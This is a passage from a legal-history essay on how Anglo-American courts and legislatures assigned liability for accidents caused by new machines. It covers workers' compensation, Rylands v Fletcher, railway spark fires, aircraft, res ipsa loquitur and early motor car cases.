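Courts resisted this reform too. They struck down early schemes in Maryland and Montana. In 1911 they also struck down New York's 1910 compulsory law, ruling that it took employers' property without due process. New York amended its constitution and passed another compulsory law in 1913. Most other states made their schemes voluntary for employers, but took all three defences away from any employer who stayed out.

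### Why employers agreed

Many employers wanted workers' compensation laws even though they raised the average payment. In *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment*, Fishback and Kantor attribute much of this support to uncertainty about what courts and legislatures would do next. Non-railway workplace accident cases in state supreme courts rose from 154 in 1900 to 490 in 1911. In Washington, the insurance rate for a new plant with every safety device more than tripled, to $1.50 per $100 of payroll. The National Association of Manufacturers endorsed workers' compensation in 1911, two years after the American Federation of Labor did.

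Gifford gives more weight to the spread of factories and industrial machinery. Manufacturing jobs became about 13% more dangerous on average between 1899 and 1909, as employment shifted towards riskier industries, but that increase is too small to explain why appeals tripled. The changes in liability law probably had more effect on when appeals rose, although there would have been far fewer claims without the machines.

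Only a statute could make this bargain binding, because American courts generally refused to enforce a private contract in which a worker gave up the right to sue before an accident happened. They feared that workers would sell that right for too little. Judges had presumed that Farwell accepted the risk of Whitcomb's negligence even though his contract did not mention it, but later judges would not hold a worker to a written promise not to sue.

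Employers also passed part of the cost on to workers. According to *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, from the same 2000 book by Fishback and Kantor, wages for non-union coal miners fell enough to offset the whole increase in expected benefits. Union members lost much less. Fishback and Kantor still think most workers gained, because they had not been able to buy this much insurance themselves.

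The new system reached far more people. In 1915, only 2.9% of bereaved families surveyed in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut received nothing. Lawyers remained involved because the two sides could still dispute whether an accident had happened at work, how badly the worker was hurt and what the worker's wage had been. The number of claims officials handled rose sharply, and some accident lawyers may have gained business. Fatal accident rates fell in manufacturing after the change but rose in coal mining, possibly because prevention cost mine owners more.

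In Britain, injured workers kept the right to sue alongside the 1897 compensation scheme, so the defence of common employment still defeated claims outside the 1880 exceptions. Parliament moved compensation for industrial injuries into national insurance in 1946 and abolished the defence in 1948. Mississippi, the last US state without a workers' compensation law, adopted one the same year.

American railway workers never gave up the right to sue in exchange for no-fault compensation. State compensation laws exempted many interstate railway workers, and the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 still governs their claims. Congress passed it to reform negligence law shortly before nearly every state replaced negligence for other workers. An engine driver who loses a hand at a misplaced switch today can recover full damages, including for pain, but must still prove that the railroad or one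 of its employees was careless. A factory worker with the same injury can collect compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

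## Strict liability for reservoirs, sparks, traction engines and aircraft

Legislatures created no-fault compensation for workers, but English judges introduced one important form of strict liability, in a case about a flooded coal mine. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks owned a textile mill and hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for it. The site lay above abandoned mine workings, including five vertical shafts filled with soil and rubbish. In 1860 the water broke through the shafts, ran along the old passages and flooded the mine of a neighbour, Thomas Fletcher, who had to abandon it.

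The engineer and the contractor had apparently noticed the shafts but carelessly failed to block them. The mill owners had left the work to them and knew nothing of the danger. *The Floodgates of Strict Liability* (Shugerman 2000) explains that the law at that time did not make people responsible for the carelessness of independent contractors. Fletcher therefore needed a rule that did not depend on whether the mill owners themselves had been negligent. He sued in 1861, lost in the first court, and won unanimously on appeal in 1866.

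Justice Colin Blackburn wrote for the appeal judges that people who bring onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the natural consequences if it gets out, however careful they were. He allowed an excuse if the victim was to blame, and perhaps if the cause was an extraordinary natural event. He compared the escaped reservoir water to straying cattle, sewage in a neighbour's cellar and fumes from an alkali works.

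The House of Lords upheld this ruling in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Lord Cairns added that it applied to a "non-natural use" of land. If water had collected on the site naturally and drained into the mine, Fletcher would have had no claim. The mill owners were liable because they had brought in water that would not otherwise have been there.

### Two burst dams

The legal historian Brian Simpson argued that two disasters had influenced the judges. A badly designed dam at Holmfirth in Yorkshire collapsed in 1852 and killed 78 people, and another dam burst in 1864 and flooded Sheffield, killing at least 238. Oliphant (2014), in *Tort Law, Risk, and Technological Innovation in England*, recounts that after Holmfirth, Parliament authorised new reservoirs only if their builders agreed to compensate the victims of any breach. Rylands was building on private land and didn't need Parliament's authority,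 so no compensation clause bound him. Blackburn's rule gave Rylands's neighbours similar protection. A proposal to require these clauses in all future reservoir Acts lapsed in 1867, the year after Blackburn's judgment.

Oliphant calls this explanation plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Neither of the two Lords who gave reasons mentioned the disasters. Cairns called the principles "extremely simple" and relied on two earlier cases about water running from one mine into another. Judges had also been arguing about strict liability for railway fires since 1858, six years before the Sheffield flood.

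### Bramwell's economic argument

George Bramwell was the only judge in the first court to side with Fletcher. In an 1862 case, he had rejected the idea that a business need not compensate individuals for the losses it caused them if the public benefited from it. The public consists of individuals, he reasoned, so an activity benefits the public only if their combined gains exceed their combined losses. The people who gain can then compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. His example was a railway that burns down a wood.

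Suppose a branch line earns £1,000 a year after running costs, and its sparks destroy £300 worth of timber. The company can pay for the timber and keep £700. If another line earns only £200 and destroys the same amount of timber, the country is £100 poorer for having it. The company would close that line under strict liability, but would keep it running under negligence, because it would owe nothing if it had taken reasonable care.

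The usual reply was that strict liability would burden useful industry. This reply is strongest when a business cannot charge for all the good it does. Suppose the second line also saves local farmers £400 but cannot charge them for it. The country is then £300 better off with the line, but strict liability would still close it.

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase raised a different difficulty, which Wilde (2019) discusses in *Railway Sparks*. A farmer who receives the full price of a crop whether or not it burns has no reason to keep it away from the track. Suppose planting a strip beside the line costs £30, the crop would sell for £40, and it burns in half of all years. On average the strip produces only £20 of crops a year, so it is not worth planting. But a farmer who can always collect £40, from a buyer or the railway, will plant it anyway.

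### Sparks from authorised engines

In 1832, seven years after the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened, a landowner complained to the company about fires in his plantation. The first reported spark case, over a burnt stack of beans, came in 1841. By the late 1850s, judges presumed that a railway had been negligent if its sparks started a fire. A company could rebut the presumption by showing it had fitted spark arrestors, which were wire caps or meshes that caught hot cinders before they left the chimney.

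Bramwell tried to go further after sparks from a Taff Vale Railway engine burnt eight acres of woodland. Both sides accepted that the company had done everything practicable to make the engine safe, but Bramwell told the jury that it could still find the company liable. He thought it was blameworthy in itself to run a machine that regularly started fires despite every precaution.

The appeal judges overturned his ruling in *Vaughan v The Taff Vale Railway Company* (1860). They held that the company was liable only if it had been negligent, because Parliament had authorised the use of locomotives. They relied on an 1832 decision about Stockton and Darlington engines that frightened horses on a nearby road. That company's solicitor, Francis Mewburn, had added a clause to its Act expressly authorising steam locomotives, and Parliament later made similar authority a standard part of railway Acts.

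Blackburn applied his own rule to a locomotive in *Jones v Festiniog Railway* (1868). The company had taken all reasonable precautions, but sparks from its engine burnt a haystack and a barn. The 1832 Act authorising the line provided only for stationary winding engines, so the company could not use the defence from *Vaughan* and had to pay. A farmer's right to compensation for this kind of fire could therefore depend on the wording of the local railway's Act.

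Most railways did have the necessary authority, so most victims still had to prove negligence. This became harder as eminent engineers testified that arrestors obstructed the draught and that better engine design had made them unnecessary. According to Wilde, the companies had largely won this argument by the start of the twentieth century.

Coase blamed government action for leaving so many of these losses uncompensated. Simpson objected that judges, not Parliament, had devised the defence of statutory authority. Wilde agrees that judges devised it, but his study of the parliamentary debates partly supports Coase on why it lasted. Members with railway interests knew the existing law favoured the companies, and they resisted attempts to change it.

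Farmers' organisations got a compensation bill before Parliament in 1900 and succeeded at the fourth attempt, with the Railway Fires Act 1905. The Act made railways pay for burnt crops without proof of negligence, even if Parliament had authorised their engines. But a committee in which the chairman of the Great Northern Railway played a prominent part had capped the payment at £100. Farmers had seven days to give notice of a claim, and they could not claim under the Act for buildings or stacked crops, so the barn and haystack in *Jones* would not have qualified.

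Parliament raised the cap to £200 in 1923 and to £3,000 in 1981, thirteen years after the last mainline steam service. Anyone with a larger loss had to prove negligence to recover the rest. One farmer who lost £4,630 of crops did so in the 1940s, after a leading locomotive designer testified that he saw no reason the railway could not have fitted a newer spark-reducing device to the engine. By contrast, in 1838, within days of the opening of its first line, Prussia had made railways strictly liable for the damage they caused.

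Steam engines on roads had no equivalent protection. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine on a public highway set fire to a hayrick, although the engine's operators had used reasonable care. The engine's owner argued that the Locomotive Act 1861, which regulated road engines, gave him the same defence as a railway. Bramwell, now on the Court of Appeal, rejected this and added that *Vaughan* was wrong. He wrote that a machine "ought to be suppressed" if its profits could not cover the damage it did.

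Arthur Balfour told the House of Commons in 1900 that the difference between road and railway engines was a "curious discrepancy". Defenders of the railways replied that railway companies, unlike the owners of road engines, had paid for their own routes and compensated landowners along the way. Judges could have reduced the discrepancy by extending strict liability to later road vehicles, but in 1908 they refused to extend it to motor buses.

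English judges have since read *Rylands* narrowly in fire cases. In 2012 the Court of Appeal considered a fire that spread from a tyre business to the premises next door. Estates Gazette summarised the ruling as saying that strict liability applies only if the dangerous thing the owner brought onto the land itself escapes, not if it merely feeds a fire that spreads. The tyre dealer had brought only tyres onto the land, whereas the railway company in *Jones* had deliberately lit the fire that its locomotive carried.

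### *Rylands* in America

Massachusetts's highest court followed *Rylands* two months after the Lords' decision, and Minnesota's did so in 1872. The New York Court of Appeals rejected it in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a case about a steam boiler that exploded. The judges reasoned that people in a civilised society give up some rights so that industry can develop for the general good. Courts in three other states also rejected the rule. New Hampshire's highest court called strict liability primitive and incompatible with industrial growth, New Jersey's insisted that liability required a wrongful act, and in 1886 Pennsylvania's cited the importance of the state's coal industry.

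For much of the twentieth century, historians took these four decisions as typical and wrote that American courts had rejected *Rylands* until the middle of that century. But when Shugerman went through the cases from the mid-1880s to the early 1910s, he counted fifteen states and the District of Columbia as accepting the rule, nine states as leaning towards it, five as wavering, and only three (New Hampshire, Washington and Kentucky) as consistently rejecting it.

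His count disproves the claim that American courts generally rejected *Rylands*, but his own claim of a strong majority depends on the nine leaning states, because the other fifteen are just under half of the 32 he classified. Some of the nine had applied a similar rule to drainage without citing *Rylands*. He lists Louisiana because of an 1860 decision, made eight years before the Lords ruled.

Shugerman attributes the change mainly to floods, above all the one at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in 1889, when a dam burst and killed about 2,000 people. The dam held back a lake owned by a club whose members included Andrew Carnegie and other wealthy industrialists. Two months after the flood, the influential *American Law Review* urged courts to adopt *Rylands*. Courts in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania softened or reversed their opposition in the 1890s, which supports his account. But Illinois,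 Iowa and California had accepted the rule by 1887, so Johnstown can explain only the later part of the change.

American legislatures dealt with railway sparks much earlier than Parliament. Massachusetts made railroads absolutely liable for fires from their engines in 1840, as its highest court noted in *Ingersoll v. Stockbridge & Pittsfield Railroad* (1864). Missouri passed a similar law, which also allowed railroads to insure property along their routes. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *St. Louis & San Francisco Ry. Co. v. Mathews* (1897). In states without such laws, courts generally required negligence and often cited *Vaughan*, although they usually expected railroads to fit spark arrestors.

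### Aircraft and the test of "common usage"

In 1938 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, included a version of strict liability in its *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of case law that courts often follow. It applied to "ultrahazardous" activities. The Institute gave flying as an example because even a well-built aeroplane was "incapable of complete control". The second *Restatement*, in 1977, called such activities "abnormally dangerous" and listed six factors for identifying them. Some lawyers now propose applying those factors to advanced AI.

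In December 1984, a small plane ran out of fuel over Seattle and landed on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage, doing $3,199.89 of damage. The trial judge held the pilot and the plane's owner strictly liable. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Co.* (1987), Washington State's highest court worked through all six factors and reversed, with Justice Callow writing for the majority that Crosby had to prove negligence.

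| Factor | Callow's view of aircraft |
|---|---|
| (a) High risk of some harm | Not shown; flying is far safer than driving |
| (b) Likelihood that any harm will be great | Present |
| (c) Inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care | Regulation and better technology reduce the risk enough |
| (d) Extent to which the activity is not "common usage" | Flying is in common usage |
| (e) Unsuitability to the place | Flying over populated areas is appropriate |
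| (f) Extent to which danger outweighs value to the community | The value is greater |

The *Restatement* gives the factors no fixed weights, so judges can reach different results on the same facts. Factor (c) might even have defeated Fletcher's claim, because a careful contractor could have blocked the old shafts.

Under factor (d), an activity can cease to be subject to strict liability as it becomes common, without any court overruling a precedent. One argument for this factor is that when nearly everyone does something, people impose similar risks on one another and share the benefits. That describes driving better than flying, since many people travel by air but few own or fly a plane. Callow did not say which group he had in mind. As an activity grows, it can do more total harm even while each flight or journey becomes safer, and under this factor the additional victims may have to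 prove negligence.

Statutes on aircraft had changed in the same direction. In 1922 the commissioners who draft model laws for the states proposed making aircraft owners strictly liable for all damage on the ground, and 23 states adopted their Act. By 1943 the commissioners considered it obsolete and withdrew it. Eighteen states still had its provisions on owners' liability in 1945. By 1987 Callow found only six states with strict liability, and it applied to owners but not pilots.

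The American Law Institute was less consistent. A New York court noted in *Crist v. Civil Air Patrol* that by 1965 the Institute had confined strict liability to flights that were hazardous in themselves, such as tests of experimental aircraft. In 1977 it again recommended strict liability for all ground damage from aircraft. Callow found no case relying on this recommendation, and he refused to impose strict liability even for test flights.

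Brachtenbach, dissenting in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*, pointed out that the same court had held a seller of wine strictly liable after a wine glass shattered in a customer's hand. He could not see why a homeowner who had done nothing should have to prove fault for a plane crash. Callow replied that airline passengers also had to prove negligence, although they were in at least as much danger.

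Passengers, however, choose to fly. Blackburn had drawn a similar distinction in 1866, when he explained why road accident victims had to prove carelessness but Fletcher did not. He thought people who used a highway accepted the unavoidable risks of traffic. But he said the same of people who merely owned property beside one, and that reasoning could extend to a homeowner like Crosby who lives under a flight path.

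## Res ipsa loquitur: proving fault without seeing it

Douglas Crosby had to prove negligence after a plane hit his garage, but he at least knew that the plane had run out of fuel. Many people hurt by machines know only that the accident happened. A passenger in a derailed train has not inspected the rails, and the people who did inspect them work for the railway. Judges therefore let juries infer carelessness from the accident itself, and had done so for half a century before one of them used the phrase "res ipsa loquitur".

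### From stagecoaches to a barrel of flour

*The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb 2007) traces the idea to *Christie v. Griggs* (1809). A sailor was riding on the roof of a stagecoach when its axle broke and threw him to the ground. Chief Justice Mansfield held that the sailor had to prove only the accident and his injuries, and that the owner then had to show that the coach was sound and the driver skilful. "What other evidence can the plaintiff give?" Mansfield asked. The jury nevertheless found for the owner.

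Railway passengers soon benefited from the same reasoning. In *Carpue v. London and Brighton Railway* (1844), the trial judge told the jury that it could presume negligence from a derailment because the company alone managed both the train and the rails. Carpue also had direct evidence that the track was out of order and the train was going too fast. In *Skinner v. London, Brighton and South Coast Railway* (1850), two of the company's trains had collided on the same track, and the plaintiff relied on the accident alone. Chief Baron Frederick Pollock told the jury that the collision was itself some evidence of negligence.

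When a passenger in another derailment made the same argument in 1858, Pollock answered that it "depends on the nature of the accident", and that a train could leave the rails without anyone having been careless.

These plaintiffs had paid a carrier to take them somewhere, but Joseph Byrne was only walking along a Liverpool street. In July 1863 a barrel of flour fell on him from the upper floor of Abel Boadle's shop and left him permanently lame. He remembered nothing of the blow. One witness had noticed the barrel only when it struck him, and another had seen it falling but did not know why it fell. The local judge ruled that there was no evidence of negligence for a jury to consider.

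On appeal, Boadle's lawyer argued that passengers were a special case because of their contracts, and that Boadle's men might have been lowering the barrel with the utmost care. Pollock rejected this in *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), saying "There are certain cases of which it may be said res ipsa loquitur" and calling it "preposterous" to make Byrne call witnesses from the warehouse to prove negligence. George Bramwell, who favoured strict liability for railway fires, added that accidents like this generally result from negligence, and that Boadle knew the cause but had chosen not to tell the jury. Byrne had sued for £700 and recovered £50.

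Bramwell gave two separate reasons, one about what usually causes such accidents and the other about which side has the information. Webb thinks the judges mainly wanted a fair result for an injured pedestrian and stretched the passenger cases to reach it.

Later courts quoted the test from *Scott v The London and St. Katherine Docks Company* (1865), in which six bags of sugar fell on a customs officer as he walked between two warehouse doors in the London docks. Chief Justice Erle stated the majority's view that an accident is reasonable evidence of carelessness, unless the defendant explains it, if two conditions are met. The defendant or his employees must have been managing the thing that caused the accident, and such accidents must not ordinarily happen when the people in charge use proper care. Erle accepted the principle but dissented on the facts because he found too little evidence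 of negligence in the trial judge's notes.

### The conditions, and what follows from meeting them

American courts traditionally applied res ipsa loquitur only when the accident was of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and the victim had not contributed to it. The last two conditions help to show that the defendant, rather than someone else, was careless.

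Control is an imperfect guide to who was negligent. A driver has exclusive control of a car she collected from the factory an hour ago, but if its brakes fail, the manufacturer is more likely to be at fault. The third *Restatement*, in a draft that the American Law Institute's members approved in 2005, therefore uses a more direct test. The jury may infer negligence if this type of accident ordinarily happens because a class of people was negligent, and the defendant is the relevant member of that class.

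Courts have also disagreed about what a plaintiff gains by meeting the conditions. Suppose Boadle calls no witnesses. If res ipsa loquitur creates only an inference, the jury may find for Byrne but does not have to. If it creates a presumption, the jury must find for him. Now suppose Boadle's workers testify that they took every care, and the jury thinks the evidence is evenly balanced. Byrne loses under either version, because he still has to persuade the jury. He wins only under a third version, in which Boadle must prove that he was not negligent.

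According to Webb, most American states treat the doctrine as an inference and some as a presumption, while the third *Restatement* omits the third version. *George v Eagle Air Services Ltd* (2009), as summarised by the Inner Temple Library, is closer to that version. After an air crash, the burden shifted to the aircraft's owners and operators to give an explanation consistent with their not having been at fault.

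The American torts scholar William Prosser blamed the confusion on the railway cases. He thought judges had mixed up an ordinary point about circumstantial evidence with the special burden of proof on carriers, and had produced a "monster child". Fenston, in *Res Ipsa Loquitur in Aviation* (1953), went further and denied that there was any doctrine. He argued that *Byrne* and *Scott* had decided only whether the plaintiff had enough evidence to go before a jury. That is a fair reading of what the judges had to decide, but Pollock also said that the defendant had to prove any facts inconsistent with negligence.

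### When an accident is good evidence of carelessness

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to calculate how strong the inference is. Reading the vertical bar as "given", it is

P(careless | accident) = P(accident | careless) × P(careless) ÷ P(accident).

Suppose a machine's operators are careless on 1% of trips, and their carelessness causes an accident on one in every 1,000 of those trips. Out of 100 million trips, 1 million are careless and produce 1,000 accidents. The other 99 million also produce some accidents, and the number of these depends on how often the machine fails when everyone has been careful.

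| Careful trips fail once in | Accidents on careful trips | Accidents on careless trips | Chance that an accident involved carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 99,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 9% |

The operators are equally careless in every row. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that negligence is more likely than not, so the accident alone is enough only if fewer than one in 99,000 careful trips ends in an accident.

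In the last row, which might describe an immature machine, careful trips still end safely 9,999 times out of 10,000. A judge could reasonably conclude that careful operators of this machine do not ordinarily have accidents, and that Erle's test is therefore met. Yet carelessness accounts for fewer than one in ten of the machine's accidents. The third *Restatement* avoids this mistake because its test is based on what usually causes the accidents that do happen.

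A new machine does not always make the inference weak. If its operators are inexperienced and careless on 10% of trips, the last row becomes 9,000 accidents on careful trips and 10,000 on careless ones, and the chance of carelessness rises to 53%. But when a machine is new, nobody yet knows either figure.

Judges have made rough comparisons of this kind without the arithmetic. During the argument in *Scott*, Justice Blackburn remarked that a ship that sinks at sea may well have had a careful crew, but that sinking in a dock is evidence of negligence. Storms at sea can sink even a well-run ship, and a dock has few comparable dangers.

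Motor cars offer only a limited test of whether judges wait for such experience to build up. By the 1930s, American courts were using the language of res ipsa loquitur in many cases about parked cars that had rolled away, but most people already knew that a properly braked car stays where it is. When two moving cars collide, the jury may be unable to tell which driver was careless. This problem did not arise in *Skinner* because the same company ran both trains. Aircraft provide a better test, because they were unfamiliar, crashes often killed everyone on board, and a mechanical failure that would merely stop a car could be fatal.

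### Aircraft and common experience

On 5 June 1929, Walter Wilson boarded a three-engined plane from Boston to New York. A few seconds after take-off, at about ten feet, the right engine stopped and the plane dived into the water. Wilson sued for the value of his clothes and belongings. The pilot testified that he had tested every engine and found each in good order. The trial judge found that the company had not been negligent, although he accepted that its evidence did not explain the engine failure.

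Massachusetts's highest court refused to apply res ipsa loquitur in *Wilson v. Colonial Air Transport, Inc.* (1932), partly because the mechanics who inspected the plane might not have worked for the company. The court also said there was "no common knowledge" of how airlines operated, inspected and repaired their planes, whereas there was a "widespread fund of information" about stagecoaches, trolley cars and trains.

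Other courts also refused to apply the doctrine. Arkansas's highest court refused by four votes to three in *Herndon v. Gregory* (1935), after a crash that killed everyone on board. In *Cohn v. United Air Lines Transport Corporation* (1937), a federal judge in Wyoming refused after a test flight killed all four men aboard, including Hanley Cohn, a pilot for another company. The judge cited government reports from 1935 that attributed only a small percentage of air accidents to carelessness. He listed air pockets, fog and stalled engines among the other causes, and thought enough might be known to apply the doctrine "in the not too distant future".

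This is close to the reasoning behind the last row of the table, but he also wrote that it would not do to "discourage the pioneer" by making him pay. That concern has no bearing on whether the pilot or mechanics had been careless.

California's highest court allowed an inference of negligence in 1932, after two aircraft collided, and an English judge did the same in *Fosbroke-Hobbes v. Airwork* (1937). He observed that planes now arrived and departed as regularly as express trains, and that by 1844 courts had applied the stagecoach rule to railways without difficulty.

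Alexander Holtzoff, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., relied on both points in *Smith v. Pennsylvania Central Airlines Corporation* (1948), after an airliner flew into a mountain in West Virginia. The airline argued that public accident reports gave the passengers' families as much information as it had. Holtzoff replied that a federal agency investigated railway wrecks too, and nobody had seen that as a reason to deny the inference against railways. He accepted that planes might crash without anyone's carelessness, but said the same was probably true of trains. In his view, the doctrine only called for an explanation from the airline, which the jury was free to accept.

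The comparison with 1844 is weaker than it looks because Carpue also had evidence of bad track and excessive speed, although railways had been carrying passengers for only about 14 years. Holtzoff distinguished nearly all the earlier refusals on the ground that the planes were private or on test flights. But Wilson had bought a ticket on a regular line, and the main difference was that his ticket called the company a "private carrier".

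*Wilson* and *Smith* were decided sixteen years apart, although courts in different states disagreed for most of that time. The interval was much shorter for one military jet, the B-47 bomber. In 1952 a B-47 caught fire and exploded over Marianna, Florida, and burning fuel fell on people and property below. The plaintiffs in *Williams v. United States of America* (1955) proved those facts, relied entirely on res ipsa loquitur, and lost. Two years later, in *Sapp v. United States* (1957), a federal judge in Louisiana allowed the inference of negligence after another B-47 crashed. He noted that the Air Force had greatly improved the B-47's design and maintenance, and that the bomber was "no longer an experimental plane".

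In *Becker v. American Airlines, Inc* (1961), a federal judge in New York described res ipsa loquitur as "firmly accepted" there for airline crashes. The plane, a Lockheed Electra, had crashed in February 1959, eleven days after its first commercial flight and after about 270 hours in the air. The judge thought that this was enough flying for the plane to no longer be experimental, and that experience of "aviation generally" justified inferring negligence from the crash.

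That reasoning depends on which machines are compared. Courts can learn a good deal about pilots and weather from decades of experience with other airliners, but much less about a fault peculiar to a new model. None of the judges who allowed the inference in these cases cited figures for how often careful flights crashed. They seem to have relied on how familiar flying had become, which is easier to observe than the crash rate but does not measure it.

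The details of a crash can also rule out innocent causes. In 1970 a private Cessna crashed after taking off in clear weather. According to LexPlug's summary of *Newing v. Cheatham*, the California Supreme Court held in 1975 that such a crash, with no apparent external cause, could establish the pilot's negligence as a matter of law if the defence offered no substantial evidence against it. An expert told the trial court that a sound investigation rules out every potential cause one by one, from human error to structural failure. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) expects the data logs of self-driving cars to help courts make similar inferences.

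### One careless person among several

In *Becker*, the plaintiffs blamed the plane's altimeters, which their manufacturer had sealed before delivery and which were still sealed when they came out of New York's East River. The judge reasoned that the altimeter manufacturer, Lockheed and the airline had each had exclusive control in turn, and he allowed an inference of negligence against all three.

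California's highest court had already stretched the condition further in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), decided a few months after it applied res ipsa loquitur to an exploding bottle in *Escola v. Coca-Cola*. Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and sued several of the people who had looked after him. Webb recounts that the court found it "manifestly unreasonable" for the defendants to insist that a patient who had been unconscious identify which of them had been careless. Under a similar rule in Roman law, a passer-by hurt by something that fell from a lodging house could sue any of the occupants, because it was impossible to know who had dropped it.

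The objection to *Ybarra* is that evidence that someone in a group was careless is weak evidence against each member. If six people treated a patient and one was careless, the chance that it was any particular one is about 17%, far below what a plaintiff normally has to prove. Fenston's general complaint, that res ipsa loquitur was breaking away from the law of negligence, applies especially well here.

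The ruling is easier to defend as a way of getting information. Medical staff may be reluctant to accuse a colleague, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to speak. But this works only if somebody saw what happened, and a nurse who was in the room for ten minutes may know no more than the patient. Ybarra would not have needed to identify who was at fault if a single employer had been liable for everyone who treated him, as the railway in *Skinner* was for the crews of both trains.

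## The motor car on the road, 1900–1976

In the first American tort suit over a motor car to reach the law reports, people on both sides had seen the accident, so nobody had to infer how it happened. In October 1898 a laundry's delivery driver stopped outside his father's house in Rochester, New York, and tied his horse to a thirty-pound weight. Jonathan West then drove along the fifteen-foot-wide street in a steam car he had built. The horse bolted and damaged the laundry's wagon.

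A city court awarded the laundry's owners $42.45: $17.45 for the wagon and harness, and $25 for the horse, which had supposedly become more nervous and so less valuable. A county judge cancelled the award in *Nason v. West* (1900). He doubted that anyone could measure the effect on the "permanent psychic equipment" of a horse that had already run away twice. He also held that a driver is not liable merely because a horse takes fright at a new kind of vehicle. Bicycles and electric streetcars had frightened horses too, and "the horses must get used to them or the driver take his chances." West would be liable only if he had driven carelessly or his machine made more noise and vapour than steam cars normally did.

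A statute that seemed to help the laundry required anyone using a steam vehicle on a public street to send a person an eighth of a mile ahead to warn travellers, and West had not done so. The judge accepted that the wording was broad enough to cover West's car but thought the legislature had been concerned with heavy traction engines. In any case, the delivery driver would not have met someone walking that far ahead.

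In April 1901 a higher court restored the $42.45 in *Mason v. West* (1901), where the laundry owner's name is spelled differently. It did so on procedural grounds, because there was some evidence of carelessness and the county judge had no power to reweigh it. The higher court agreed that cars had a right to use the streets, and neither court suggested that West could be liable without negligence. The county judge's ruling was overturned within a year, but much of its reasoning survived. California's highest court was still citing it in 1997, in a case about a garbage truck that had frightened a horse.

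Most of the earliest car suits concerned frightened horses (Pearl 2020, *Hands Off the Wheel*, drawing on Graham's study). Legislatures also dealt with this problem. A New York law quoted in *Murphy v. Wait* required motorists to stop whenever someone with a restive horse raised a hand. But by 1912 New York had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages, so the kind of accident typical of the first precedents was already becoming rare.

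Plaintiffs in these early suits usually blamed the driver, even though the cars were often badly made. In December 1900 *Scientific American* reported that tyres coming off the wheels that steered the car had caused many accidents. Pearl explains that it was hard to say how a car should be made while the technology was so unsettled, whereas everyone had an opinion about speeding. Claims against manufacturers also faced legal obstacles.

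### Vicious dogs, locomotives and carriages

Like coachmen a century earlier, drivers often had too little money to be worth suing. Vicarious liability made an employer pay for a chauffeur's carelessness, but only while the chauffeur was doing the employer's work. In one federal case, a car broke down on the way from Atlantic City to Philadelphia, and the owner left his driver to repair it and bring it on. While waiting for a ferry, the driver took somebody about a mile back along the road and hit a horse and buggy. The detour had nothing to do with the owner, so he was not liable. Injured people therefore looked for an analogy that would make owners liable no matter who was driving.

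In September 1905, a nineteen-year-old called Percy Pybus drove into a group of children playing in an Atlanta street and killed one of them, Branch Lewis Jr. Pybus had no licence and had got the car from the owner's son. Lewis's mother sued the owner and the men who ran the garage where he kept the car. Her lawyers compared the car to a ferocious animal, because people who keep an animal they know to be vicious must pay for the harm it does, however carefully they guard it.

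Judge Powell rejected the comparison between cars and dangerous animals in *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907). He wrote that people should fear "the ferocity of those who drive them", not the cars themselves. Unlike a dog, which can escape and bite someone on its own, a car needs a driver. Powell thought Pybus, the driver, was old enough to answer for his own conduct, and a criminal court had already convicted him of involuntary manslaughter. Mrs. Lewis recovered nothing from the people who had let him have the car.

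Most courts agreed. *The Law of Automobiles* (Huddy, 1909), an early treatise by a New York lawyer, reported that courts did not class cars with vicious animals or hold owners liable for how borrowers drove them. The Illinois Supreme Court took the same view in *Arkin v. Page* (1919).

A year later, in *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), Florida's highest court compared the car to a locomotive instead. An employee of the Southern Cotton Oil Company had taken a company car on a personal errand and carelessly injured Anderson, who won $7,500. The court upheld the award. Cars and locomotives in storage were "almost as harmless as canary birds", it said, but both were dangerous in use, and an owner who let someone else operate one had to answer for that person's negligence. The victim still had to prove that the driver had been careless, so this was a form of vicarious liability, not strict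 liability for every accident.

The Florida judges relied heavily on death figures. Huddy's first edition had argued that cars were not dangerous because they caused only 5 of the 3,482 deaths reported to Chicago's coroner in 1905. By 1919, cars killed 420 people in Cook County, which includes Chicago, while railroads killed 208. The judges noted that Huddy had dropped the 1905 figures from later editions but kept his conclusion.

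The National Safety Council, which the Florida judges also quoted, found that deaths were rising almost exactly in proportion to the number of cars, so the judges' figures do not show that individual cars had become more dangerous. The figure for 1905 was low mainly because there were few cars. Yet the judges treated the spread of cars as a reason to extend liability, whereas in *Crosby* the spread of flying was a reason to limit it.

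Florida's rule is still in force, and a Florida appeal court restated it in 2025. According to *Emerson v. Lambert* (2023), Florida is now the only state that uses this doctrine to make car owners responsible, although several others, including New York and California, impose some owner liability by statute. Florida's legislature narrowed the rule in 1986 by exempting companies that lease cars for a year or more, and again in 1999 by capping what private owners must pay. Congress later barred states from making rental companies pay merely because they own the car.

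*Emerson* arose from a 2015 crash in which Kyle Lambert drove his father's car into a motorcyclist, Bruce Emerson, and left him quadriplegic. The jury assessed Emerson's damages at about $27.4 million and found him a quarter to blame, and further deductions reduced the judgment to about $18.9 million. The cap limited Kyle's father's liability to $600,000, so Emerson also sought the full sum from Kyle's mother, who normally drove the car and had lent it to Kyle that evening. Florida's Supreme Court refused to hold her liable as well, partly because doing so would let plaintiffs avoid the cap whenever a family shared a car.

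### England and the skidding bus

English judges had precedents for treating motor vehicles more strictly. In 1861 a traction engine frightened a coach's horses and the coachman was thrown off. Nobody showed that the engine could have been built or operated differently, but Chief Justice Erle told the jury that its owner was liable if he knew of the danger. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), the court also applied strict liability when sparks from a traction engine set fire to a hayrick.

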